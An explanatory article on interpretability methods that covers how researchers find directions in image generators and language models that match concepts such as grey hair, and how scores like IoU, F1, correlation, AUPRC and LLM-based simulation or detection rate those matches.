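# How to measure whether a latent dimension matches a human concept

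## What does it mean for a latent dimension to match a concept?

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through many intermediate values. Researchers often label one of these values with an everyday word, reporting, for instance, that an image generator has a control for grey hair or that a language model has a unit for the past tense. Such a label is a hypothesis, and it can be wrong in several ways. The value may rise on faces without grey hair, it may track wrinkles as well as grey hair, or it may track grey hair perfectly but have no effect on the hair that the generator draws. To test how well a latent dimension matches a concept, researchers measure each of these failures.

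### Activations, dimensions and directions

A network computes in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights learned during training, adds up the results, and usually passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations, and the unit that produces each one is a neuron. A layer's activations form a list, h, which gives the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A language model produces such a list at every layer for every token (a word or piece of a word).

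Image generators have another kind of internal number. Many experiments on faces used generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which train a generator against a second network that classifies images as real or generated. The generator turns a list of random numbers, called the latent code, into a picture. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) studied a generator called StyleGAN2 in *StyleSpace Analysis*. StyleGAN2 converts the random code into a second code of 512 numbers and then into 9,088 "style parameters", each of which adjusts one channel of the image computation. A latent dimension is any one of these internal numbers, whether a neuron's activation or one coordinate of a code.

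A direction mixes several dimensions. It is a list of weights, d, as long as h itself, and its value for a given input is the dot product d·h: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up. With two neurons at h = (2, 1) and a direction d = (0.6, 0.8), the value is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. The same weights also serve to change the network's state. Steering, in its basic form, replaces h while the model runs with

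h' = h + αd

where α sets the strength. With α = 3 the new state is (3.8, 3.4), and its value along d is 5, up by exactly 3 because d has length one. The later layers then run on h' instead of h.

Both operations depend on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction. If the hypothesis holds, a dot product with that direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction makes the output express the concept more. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings and lists counterexamples, including concepts spread over several interacting subspaces.

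### Why one neuron often answers to several concepts

A single neuron is the obvious place to look for a concept, and sometimes that works. But neurons, especially in language models, are often polysemantic, which means each one becomes active for several concepts that seem unrelated. There are two main explanations for this.

Concepts may sit along clean directions that don't line up with the neurons. Suppose a layer of two neurons stores grey hair and glasses along perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. The first neuron's activation is then 0.71 × (grey hair) + 0.71 × (glasses), so it responds to both. The layer has lost no information, since rotating the axes back by 45 degrees recovers each concept exactly. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use a rotation of this kind to show that neurons can be polysemantic purely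 because of the coordinate system. This is less likely where ReLU acts on each neuron separately, because training then has some incentive to line concepts up with the axes. In the residual stream of a language model, the running sum that every layer reads from and adds to, no operation singles out the axes, so there is little reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything.

The other explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions. A space can have only as many mutually perpendicular directions as dimensions, so some of the properties' directions must overlap. Shi and colleagues give the example of three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, where the dot product of any two is −1/2. If one property is present with strength t, the readings along the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2. ReLU sets the two negative values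 to zero, which leaves the correct readout. If all three properties are present with equal strength, the directions cancel to zero, and no decoder can distinguish that state from one where no property is present. The scheme therefore works only when the properties are sparse, meaning that few of them occur together.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks can store more properties than they have dimensions. The researchers trained networks to represent five properties of differing importance in two dimensions. When all five were usually present, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, the networks stored four, in two pairs, with the two properties in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, they stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. A large model has far more room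 for this, because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

It is less clear how much of the polysemanticity in large language models comes from superposition. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis in these models, and they point to a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own. The cause affects how cleanly a concept can be measured. If the axes are only rotated, a better choice of direction can isolate each concept completely. Under superposition, a measurement along one direction also picks up a little of the neighbouring concepts whenever they are present, so some impurity in the scores is to be expected.

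### Where candidate features come from

Here, a feature is whatever unit a researcher tests. The simplest candidates are the network's own neurons or latent codes. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) tested individual units of image generators. They compared the area where each unit was active with the area where a segmentation model, which labels every pixel, found trees, tables or sofas. One unit in a dining-room generator matched tables of different colours, materials and viewpoints. Usually, several units matched the same kind of object. In one layer of a living-room generator, 65 of the 512 units matched sofas.

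A second method uses labelled examples to find a direction for a concept. It trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept from activations. The probe is usually linear, with score w·h + b for activations h, and its weights w are the direction. *InterFaceGAN* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to generated faces. For each attribute, such as eyeglasses, it uses a flat boundary in the latent space between codes that produce the attribute and codes that do not. If n is the unit vector perpendicular to that boundary, n·z gives a score for the attribute in a latent code z, and z + αn edits the attribute.

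Difference of means is simpler still. It subtracts the average activations over examples without the concept from the average over examples with it. If the averages are (3, 1) with the concept and (1, 1) without it, the direction is (2, 0), which lies entirely along the first neuron. Wu and colleagues used a similar method to find single channels. They compared the style parameters of grey-haired portraits with the average over all generated portraits, and ranked each channel by how far and how consistently it deviated. They tried small sets for three attributes, and 10 to 30 portraits were often enough to put a verified control channel among the top five.

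Both methods can find only what somebody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list, a, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the original from that list:

a = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec a + b_dec

Here σ is a nonlinear function, and training sets the matrices W and the offsets b. In the standard version, training minimises the squared difference between h and ĥ plus a penalty on the total size of a, which pushes most entries to zero. Later versions keep only the k largest entries, or set any entry below a learned threshold to zero. Each entry of a is one SAE feature, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction, d. Researchers usually name the features after training, by looking at the inputs that activate each one most.

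To steer with an SAE, a researcher changes one entry of a and decodes. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) also add back h − ĥ, the part of h that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Everything except the edited entry then cancels, which leaves h' = h + (new value − old value) × d, the same operation as before. An SAE feature reads through a row of W_enc but writes through a column of W_dec, and these are different lists of numbers, so a feature that reads a concept well may not write it well.

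### Three claims behind one label

A researcher who calls a feature "grey hair" may be making one or more of three claims. The first, reading, is that the feature is active when grey hair is present. The second, exclusivity, is that the feature carries no other concept. The third, control, is that changing the feature changes grey hair and nothing else.

Published definitions often combine these. Barez and colleagues give the example of a "blue" neuron that is strongly active on the word "blue", close to zero otherwise, and able to push the output towards or away from blue things. Their general definition of a feature is looser. It requires the activation to predict the concept and have a causal effect on it, but sets no condition on other concepts. Shi and colleagues instead distinguish six levels of evidence. A concept that a decoder can recover accurately reaches the second level, while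 the fifth requires an intervention that changes behaviour through the claimed pathway. They warn that one level does not imply the next.

The rotated neuron from the earlier example passes on reading, because it is active whenever grey hair is present. It fails on exclusivity, because it is equally active for glasses. It also fails on control, because raising it by 1 adds 0.71 of both grey hair and glasses.

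Wu and colleagues made hair grey in portraits in three ways, setting the strength so that each edit changed a grey-hair classifier's score by the same amount. One edit used a direction found by InterFaceGAN, which separates thousands of positive examples from thousands of negative ones, so the direction tracks the attribute more or less by construction. This edit sometimes added wrinkles too. A direction from GANSpace, a method that finds directions without labels, aged the rest of the face. The single style channel appeared to change only the hair. Shen and colleagues' geometry accounts for the wrinkles. Moving a distance α along one unit direction n₁ changes the reading along another, n₂, by α(n₁·n₂), which is zero only if the two directions are perpendicular. If the directions for grey hair and age have a dot product of 0.4, a grey-hair edit of strength 3 also adds 1.2 along the age direction.

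A concept can even be readable from a dimension that has no control over it. Bau and colleagues noted that one of their units could be active wherever a tree appears without being what draws the tree. They checked by setting groups of units to zero, and trees disappeared from pictures of churches while the buildings stayed.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) describe one feature that detects a concept but fails to steer toward it, and another that does the reverse. They studied SAE features of Gemma 2, a family of open language models that Google released in 2024. For each feature, they listed the tokens that its direction promotes in the output and checked whether the tokens that most activate the feature were on the list. One feature promoted variants of the word "primary", and 82% of its top activating tokens were on the list. But when they steered with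 it after the opening "She saw a", a medium strength produced a sentence about a teacher, and a high strength produced "school" repeatedly, as though the previous word had been "primary". The other feature promoted "hair", though none of its top activating tokens were hair words. At the right strength, it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Someone naming the feature from the inputs that activate it would have missed this effect. Mueller and colleagues found that even features that predicted only one concept often changed several when steered.

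### Where concept labels come from, and how broad they are

Each of these tests needs an external label for whether the concept is present. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025), which brings 19 earlier evaluation methods under one framework, lists the usual sources. Researchers can use a dataset that is already annotated, or have crowdworkers judge each input and use the share who see the concept as the label. A language model can replace the raters, for example by predicting from the concept's description how active the neuron should be on each token. Researchers can also generate inputs and use the prompts as labels, but these labels are correct only when the generator follows the prompt.

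Generated faces have no annotations, so both face studies labelled them with classifiers trained on CelebA, a collection of annotated celebrity photographs. The concept being tested is therefore whatever the classifier detects. If the classifier uses wrinkles as a sign of grey hair, an edit that adds wrinkles is wrongly counted as adding grey hair. To limit doubtful labels when comparing latent spaces, Wu and colleagues kept only the 2% of images with the highest scores and the 2% with the lowest scores on each attribute. This makes the labels more reliable, but the results then cover only clear cases and leave out, for example, hair that is only starting to grey. Mueller and colleagues avoided the problem by generating sentences from a grammar that fixes voice, tense, sentiment and subject area in advance. Their labels are correct by design, but their text is much less varied than what a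 language model normally processes.

Even with perfect labels, a researcher still has to decide how broad the concept should be. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. If the neuron is named "animal", every picture that activates it fits the name, but half the animals don't activate it. If it is named "dog", both dogs activate it, but so does the cat. Only "pet" avoids both kinds of error, so a useful agreement score has to count both. The name "animal" would fit a true "dog" neuron even worse, because only two of the six animals would activate it. Yet a researcher who looked only at the pictures that activate it, a very common check, would see only animals and find no fault with the name.

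A concept's breadth also affects whether a single channel can control it. Wu and colleagues looked for controlling channels for 26 face attributes and found at least one for 16 of them. Sharply defined attributes such as grey hair had exactly one, while bangs had several, each producing a different hairstyle. For "young" and "chubby" they found no single channel that changed the attribute cleanly. Youth in a face combines skin, hair and shape, so the word may be too broad for one dimension, and the lack of a clean channel need not be a defect of the generator.

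## How is agreement between a feature's activity and a concept scored?

Researchers score how well a feature matches a concept by comparing two lists. List a holds the feature's activation on each input in a test set. List c holds the concept's label for each of the same inputs, which is 1 if the concept is present, 0 if it is absent, or a fraction if raters disagree. A formula s(a, c) gives the score. Oikarinen and colleagues call this common form NeuronEval. Evaluations differ in where the labels come from, which inputs they cover, whether each entry represents a whole input, a pixel or a token, and which formula they use. Few of the studies they reviewed gave a reason for their formula, although the choice can determine which label scores highest.

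### Precision, recall, F1 and IoU

The simplest formulas treat both lists as yes or no. A label of 0.5 or more usually counts as yes. For the activations, somebody has to pick a threshold. Many studies count the highest few per cent as active. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a test of sparse autoencoders on artificial data whose true features are known, counts any value above zero, which suits features that are at zero nearly all the time. Each input then falls into one of four groups:

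- true positive (TP): the feature is active and the concept is present
- false positive (FP): the feature is active but the concept is absent
- false negative (FN): the feature is inactive but the concept is present
- true negative (TN): the feature is inactive and the concept is absent

Four common scores follow from the sizes of these groups:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

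F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

Precision is the share of the feature's active inputs that contain the concept. Recall is the share of the concept's inputs that activate the feature. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either one is low. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of inputs with both the activity and the concept by the number with at least one of them. F1 and IoU always rank labels in the same order because F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). When concepts are rare, it matters a lot that none of these formulas includes true negatives (TN), the inputs with neither the activity nor the concept.

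Take again the pets neuron, which is active on two dogs and a cat but not on the other three animals. Four possible labels get these scores:

| Label | Precision | Recall | IoU | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

If a neuron fires on all pets and nothing else, "pet" and "animal" both get perfect precision, and "pet", "dog" and "cat" all get perfect recall. Only "pet" gets a perfect IoU or F1 score. These definitions treat the neuron as a detector of the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues swap the names precision and recall because they treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity.

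The popular check in which raters look only at a feature's most activating inputs measures precision. It is popular partly because nobody has to label the thousands of inputs on which the feature is inactive. Some newer work accounts for both false positives and false negatives. For instance, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) pairs each annotated attribute with the SAE feature that has the highest F1 for it.

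### Network Dissection

IoU scoring of single units in vision goes back to *Network Dissection* by Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017). They studied convolutional networks, image classifiers in which each unit produces a map of activations that shows where in the picture the unit is active. For the labels, they merged several annotated collections into a dataset named Broden, which covers colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. People had outlined most of the concepts pixel by pixel.

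The procedure treats each unit as though its job were to outline a concept. The researchers ran the whole dataset through the network and set a separate threshold for each unit, so that its activation exceeded the threshold at 0.5% of all locations. They enlarged each activation map to the size of the annotations and marked the area above the threshold. Then they compared the marked area, M, with the annotated area of each concept, L, over all the relevant images:

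IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|

Suppose a unit marks 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 3,000, and 600 pixels belong to both. The IoU for "lamp" is 600 / (1,000 + 3,000 − 600), or about 0.18. The researchers repeated this for 1,197 concepts, gave each unit its best-scoring label, and counted the unit as a detector if its IoU exceeded 0.04. They summarised each layer by how many different concepts its units detected.

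The fixed activation threshold limits how high IoU can go, so a cut-off of 0.04 is stricter than it looks. If sky covers 10% of the pixels, a unit that marks 0.5% of them can reach at most 0.005 / 0.10 = 0.05, even when every marked pixel is sky. A unit that marked pixels at random would get about 0.005. An IoU of 0.04 is therefore well above chance for a large concept, but a unit can reach it while missing most of the concept's area. The fixed threshold also makes IoU values hard to compare between concepts of different sizes. Bau and colleagues reported that moving the cut-off changed how many detectors each network had but not how the networks ranked.

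Human raters also checked the labels for AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier trained here to recognise places. Among units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, because Broden had too few words for the simple patterns found there. More generally, the method gives a poor score to a unit that responds perfectly to something outside the concept list.

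In another experiment, the researchers applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer and scored the rotated axes as if they were units. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, even though the rest of the network could be adjusted to classify exactly as before. In that layer, single neurons matched human concepts much more often than arbitrary directions did.

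A later critique, *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), objected that even in the network with the best results only a small fraction of units passed the 0.04 cut-off, and that a match does not show whether the network uses the unit for that concept. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) still applied the cut-off to 512 learned directions in an image classifier and counted 407 as interpretable, covering 269 concepts. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) keeps the IoU formula but lets the label be a logical combination of concepts, such as "cat or dog", which suits polysemantic units better.

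### Scores that keep the size of the activation

A threshold makes a barely active feature look the same as a strongly active one. Pearson correlation avoids this by using the activations as they are:

r = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) / (σₐ σ_c)

Here ā and c̄ are the averages of the two lists, and σₐ and σ_c are their standard deviations. The result is 1 when activation rises exactly linearly with the label and 0 when there is no linear relation. For the pets neuron, the correlation is 1 with "pet", 0.71 with "dog" and 0.45 with "cat". It is undefined for "animal" because every picture shows an animal, so the label's standard deviation is zero. Cosine similarity is the same calculation without subtracting the averages.

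Mean activation difference is a simpler score, equal to a feature's average activation on inputs with the concept minus its average on inputs without it. If a feature averages 2.5 on grey-haired faces and 0.5 on other faces, the difference is 2.0.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that the feature is more active on a random input with the concept than on a random input without it, counting ties as half. It depends only on how the feature ranks inputs. A useless feature gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of language models trained on proteins, assigns each neuron to the concept for which its AUC is highest.

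The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is computed from the same ranking by lowering the activation threshold step by step, recording precision and recall at each step, and averaging precision across the levels of recall. AUC and AUPRC can differ widely. For example, suppose 10 of 1,000 inputs contain the concept. The feature is most active on 10 inputs that don't contain it, next most active on the 10 that do, and least active on the other 980. AUC is 0.99 because each input with the concept outranks 980 of the 990 without it. AUPRC is only 0.33 because the ten strongest activations are all on inputs without the concept.

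This example does not establish that AUPRC is better in general. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) disputes the widespread claim that AUPRC is the superior way to compare classifiers whenever positives are rare, and shows that it can favour improvements for subgroups in which positives are more common. *Resolving power* (2023) points out that the estimated precision-recall curve is imprecise when samples are few and positives are rare. For checking feature labels, the narrower question is whether a score drops when the label becomes too broad or too narrow.

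### What happens when the concept is rare

Suppose a feature is active on 10 of 1,000 inputs. An exact label covers those 10, a label that is too broad covers those 10 and 10 more, and a label that is too narrow covers only 5 of them. Each label can be scored against the feature's activity by treating activity as 1 and inactivity as 0. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which activity and label agree, (TP + TN)/n. Balanced accuracy takes either the activity or the label as the truth, which gives two versions, and averages the agreement on its positive inputs with the agreement on its negative inputs.

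| Score | Exact | Too broad | Too narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Recall | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.99 | 0.995 |
| Balanced accuracy, activity as truth | 1 | 0.995 | 0.75 |
| Balanced accuracy, label as truth | 1 | 0.75 | 0.997 |
| Mean activation difference | 1 | 0.50 | 0.995 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

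The feature is inactive on half of the inputs that fit the broad label, yet accuracy is 0.99 because the 980 inputs where the feature is inactive and the label is absent count as agreement. A label that fit only 10 inputs, all with the feature inactive, would still score 0.98. Balanced accuracy, which was designed for uneven data, has the same problem with the broad label. With activity as the truth, the label agrees with all 10 active inputs and 980 of the 990 inactive ones, and the average of 1 and 0.990 is 0.995. When both lists are yes or no, AUC equals balanced accuracy, so it has the same weakness. IoU, F1 and correlation are clearly lower for both bad labels.

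### Testing the scores themselves

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this kind of comparison into two tests and applied them to 18 scores. Both tests start from a feature and its correct label. The missing-labels test randomly deletes half of the positive labels, which imitates a concept that is too narrow. The extra-labels test randomly adds false positive labels until the number of positive labels doubles, which imitates a concept that is too broad. The score should fall in both tests. The researchers rescaled every score to run from 0 to 1. A score passed if it fell by more than 0.001 for over 90% of features in both tests, on real units and on idealised neurons that match a concept perfectly.

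The real units came from eight settings, including output and hidden neurons of image classifiers, concept detectors in models of bird photographs, and output neurons of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The five scores that passed were F1, IoU, correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC. The table gives the main scores' average results on real units, and their results from a further experiment on units whose function is known.

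| Score | Falls with missing labels | Falls with extra labels | Known-function test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | 0.877 |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | 0.867 |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | 0.841 |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | 0.814 |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | 0.814 |
| Recall | 46% | 100% | 0.804 |
| AUC, activity as truth | 95% | 59% | 0.765 |
| AUC, label as truth | 53% | 100% | 0.757 |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | 0.722 |
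| Mean activation difference | 60% | 99% | 0.695 |
| Precision | 99% | 0% | 0.672 |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 88% | 60% | 0.661 |

Rare concepts account for most of the failures. For an idealised neuron active on a share γ of inputs, doubling the labels lowers accuracy by γ and balanced accuracy (with activity as the truth) by γ / (2(1 − γ)). These drops are 0.1 and 0.056 at γ = 0.1, but 0.001 and 0.0005 at γ = 0.001, which is too small to notice. IoU drops by 0.5 and F1 by one third however rare the concept is. Real data showed the same pattern, with more scores passing on the bird photographs, where every concept appeared in at least 5% of images, than on ImageNet, a standard photograph collection in which each class makes up 0.1%. SAE features are an especially hard case because training pushes them to be active rarely.

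Precision and recall fail for a different reason. Adding labels to inputs cannot lower precision, because no active input loses its label. Deleting labels at random leaves recall unchanged on average, because it removes active and inactive inputs from the labeled set in the same proportion.

Random additions and deletions may not resemble the mistakes people make when naming features, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests on ImageNet with real broader and narrower categories from the WordNet dictionary. The same five scores stayed above 90%, but some failing scores improved. With real broader categories, AUC with activity as the truth fell for 52% of neurons instead of 17%.

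In the known-function test, the researchers used units whose correct label is known, mostly output neurons trained to signal one class or predict one token. They scored every unit against every candidate concept, then again used AUPRC, this time over the unit-concept pairs, to measure how consistently correct pairs ranked above incorrect ones. A perfect result is 1. Averaged over ten settings, correlation scored highest at 0.877, F1 and IoU both scored 0.814, and AUC with activity as the truth scored 0.765. The researchers suggest that correlation and the other graded scores did better because thresholding loses information and no single threshold suits every neuron.

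How well each score performs depends heavily on the list of candidate labels, which these averages don't show. With only the 1,000 ImageNet classes and correct annotations, almost every score was close to perfect, and precision reached 0.999. Adding 400 broader categories, each with its own unit, reduced precision to 0.083, because a broad category covers all the inputs that activate a narrow unit. F1 fell to 0.876 and correlation to 0.940. A study with no overly broad candidate labels can therefore make a weak score look reliable. When the labels came from SigLIP, an image-text model, instead of people, AUPRC did best in all three settings, with correlation or mean activation difference close behind.

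### What passing does not guarantee

Oikarinen and colleagues describe their tests as necessary but not sufficient, and their results for cosine similarity show why. It passed both tests and came second on units of known function. But when the researchers added 1 to every activation of the bird model's concept neurons, its result on the known-function test dropped from 0.90 to 0.04, while the results for every other score stayed the same. The shift changes nothing important, since the next layer can cancel a constant. Cosine similarity rates a feature with a high average activation as a match for any concept that is nearly always present.

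The 90% pass mark also applies to averages. In the missing-labels test on the output neurons of one place classifier, F1 and IoU fell for only 57% of neurons, and AUPRC fell for 84%. Output neurons may also not be typical, because training assigns each one a single labelled class but doesn't assign concepts to hidden neurons.

No score can distinguish two concepts that have the same labels throughout the test set. If every grey-haired face in the set has wrinkles and no other face does, the labels for "grey hair" and "wrinkles" are identical, so each of the 18 scores gives a feature the same value for both concepts. A high score supports only the claim that a feature detects a concept in the tested inputs, and even that claim needs a comparison with shuffled labels or an untrained network.

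### Why the choice of inputs can spoil a good score

Rare concepts also make scores hard to estimate. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derived bounds on the error in these estimates. With 95% probability, the error in accuracy is at most √(ln 40 / (2n)) for n inputs, which is 0.04 for 1,000. For IoU, n is the number of inputs that have the activity, the label or both. In the broad-label example, n is 20, so the estimate of 0.50 could be off by as much as 0.30. Reducing the margin to 0.05 would take about 740 such inputs, or about 37,000 inputs in total. For precision, n is the number of active inputs, and for recall it is the number of labelled ones. The bound is wider when a researcher searches many concepts and reports the best match.

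Because labelling so many inputs is expensive, evaluators often use top-and-random sampling, in which half of the inputs are those that activate the feature most and the other half are drawn at random. In the example, such a sample could consist of the 10 active inputs and 10 random inactive ones. Only 10 of the 990 inactive inputs carry the overly broad label, so about nine times in ten the sample contains none of them. Label and activity then agree perfectly, and the correlation is 1 instead of 0.70. If the sample contains one, the correlation is still 0.90. Because the sample consists largely of inputs that measure precision, correlation becomes, like precision, insensitive to overly broad labels. In tests by Oikarinen and colleagues with 25 top and 25 random inputs, correlation detected extra labels for only 60% of units.

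Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, had already shown the consequences in a language model. They imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is labelled "2000 and 2001". If the label is scored on the five texts that activate the neuron most and five random texts, the error shows up only if a random text contains "2001". If 0.1% of texts do, the chance is about 0.5%. They then took 300 neurons from GPT-2 XL whose GPT-4-written labels had scored at least 0.8 on such samples, and tested the labels on new sentences, some chosen to fit the label and some to activate the neuron. The labels had a mean F1 of 0.56, with recall of 0.64 and precision of 0.50. (Huang and colleagues also use those two names the other way round.) Among these neurons, the original score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, but the original scores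 all fell in a narrow range at the top, which can weaken a correlation.

A mixed sample can also reward a predictor just for knowing which texts are top texts and which are random, because top texts have higher average activations. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found that a predictor given only each text's average activation reached a correlation of 0.288 on OpenAI's samples for GPT-2 XL, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4 predicting activations from the label.

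Weighting each input according to how unlikely it was to be drawn corrects the bias from oversampling active inputs as the sample grows. In the small example, each of the 10 inactive inputs would stand for 99. With so few inputs the estimate still varies widely, from 1 if no wrongly labelled input is drawn to 0.29 if one is. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, reduced this noise by using SigLIP to predict which images contain the concept. They drew images more often where the prediction and the activation suggested a large contribution to the correlation, and then applied the weights. This needed about 30 times fewer images than uniform sampling for the same error.

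Human error is a separate problem, since the crowdworkers in that study were wrong about 13% of the time. If 10 of 1,000 images contain the concept, a single worker with that error rate would correctly mark about 9 of them and wrongly mark about 129 others. The researchers therefore combined several ratings using Bayes' rule, with SigLIP's estimate as the starting probability. This cut the number of ratings needed by a further factor of about five.

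The study used the method to compare five ways of labelling neurons, on 100 hidden neurons from each of two image classifiers. The best had an average correlation of only 0.19, and the others had between 0.12 and 0.16. Remaining errors in the ratings may have lowered these figures, but describing each neuron with a single concept also matters. In an automated comparison on one of the classifiers, the best method's correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.35 when it could describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, averaging just under two per neuron.

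## How is a match scored when the concept is only a phrase, or has no name?

The scores described so far need a list of candidate concepts and a label for every input. An SAE for a language model can have a million features, and many respond to patterns that no standard annotated dataset covers, such as the word "stop" after "don't". So researchers have a language model propose a phrase describing each feature, then use a model to test the phrase. Image models can also be evaluated with a score that needs no names.

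### Automated descriptions

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2. They gave GPT-4 texts that activated a neuron, with the activation at each token, and it wrote a short phrase describing what the texts had in common. OpenAI published descriptions for all 307,200 neurons and noted that people still wrote better ones.

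Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to SAEs in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. For each feature, they gave Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, 40 activating texts of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked. Describing a million features this way costs about $200. Descriptions by Llama, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a person got similar scores, so the gap between models and human writers had mostly closed by then. Neuronpedia, a public website that stores features and their descriptions, has since added descriptions by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *SAEExplainer* (2026).

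The choice of texts affects how broad the phrase is. The phrases Llama wrote from only the texts that activate a feature most were short and specific, but they failed on weaker activations. Those it wrote from texts across the whole range of activations covered more cases but were sometimes too broad to be useful.

Phrases are also ambiguous. "Belt" could mean that exact string, any form of the word, or anything worn around the waist. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaces free phrases with a small formal language that has separate symbols for exact strings, word forms and categories, and rules for combining them. Descriptions written in this language scored about as well as ordinary phrases and were shorter, with a median length of 41 characters, against 55 and 139 for two standard methods.

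CLIP-Dissect, which Oikarinen and Weng published in 2023, automatically names neurons in image models. It uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, to score each word in a candidate list across many images. It then picks the word whose scores best match the neuron's activations on those images.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

In simulation scoring, which Bills and colleagues introduced, a model reads the phrase and a text, then predicts the feature's activation at each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations over all tokens in the test texts.

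The research organisation EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose the phrase describing it is only "the word stop" and the test text is "Please don't stop now". If each word is one token, the true activations might be 0, 0, 8 and 0. A model predicting activations from the phrase would give the same values, so the correlation is 1. If the test also includes "The bus will stop here", the model wrongly predicts 8 for the second "stop", and the correlation over all nine words falls to 0.66. The phrase is too broad, but this lowers the score only if a test text contains "stop" without "don't" or "won't" before it, which is rare in the usual samples of top-activating and random texts. EleutherAI concludes that simulation scoring favours broad descriptions.

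Paulo and colleagues proposed detection scoring as an alternative that takes less compute. The model judges only whether each whole text activates the feature, and the score is the balanced accuracy of its answers. In fuzzing, some tokens in each text are marked, and the model judges whether the marked tokens fit the phrase. A phrase that names the right tokens but the wrong context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

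Detection includes more inactive texts than simulation usually does, but it can miss the same error. If one of 100 random inactive texts contains "stop", the phrase "the word stop" leads to one false acceptance, and balanced accuracy is 0.995. If all 100 contained an ordinary "stop", balanced accuracy would be 0.5, no better than guessing. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that the way inactive texts are selected needs more work.

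The main advantage of detection and fuzzing over simulation is cost. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features on 100 texts each with Llama 70B would cost $588 by detection and $676 by fuzzing. Simulation would cost $3,600 if the model predicts a whole text at once, which many commercial services don't support, and $18,700 if it predicts one token at a time.

Fuzzing and detection take less compute than simulation, but they agreed with people about as well or better. In the same study, people rated on a four-point scale how well 81 descriptions fitted 700 texts in total. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. In *SFAL* (Mercorio, Pallucchini and colleagues, 2025), four experts rated descriptions of SAE features, and the rank correlations for fuzzing were somewhat lower, at 0.56 on Gemma 2 and 0.60 on Llama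 3.1. These experts saw only the texts that activated each feature most, so their ratings cannot show whether a description is too broad.

Mercorio and colleagues also proposed a score that doesn't use a language model as judge. For each feature, it ranks the features with the most similar descriptions and the features most often active alongside it, then measures how well the two rankings agree. The best version of the score had a rank correlation with the experts' judgments of 0.63 on Gemma and 0.60 on Llama. The score can be misleading when features are often active together but differ in meaning, such as one for a verb and one for its object.

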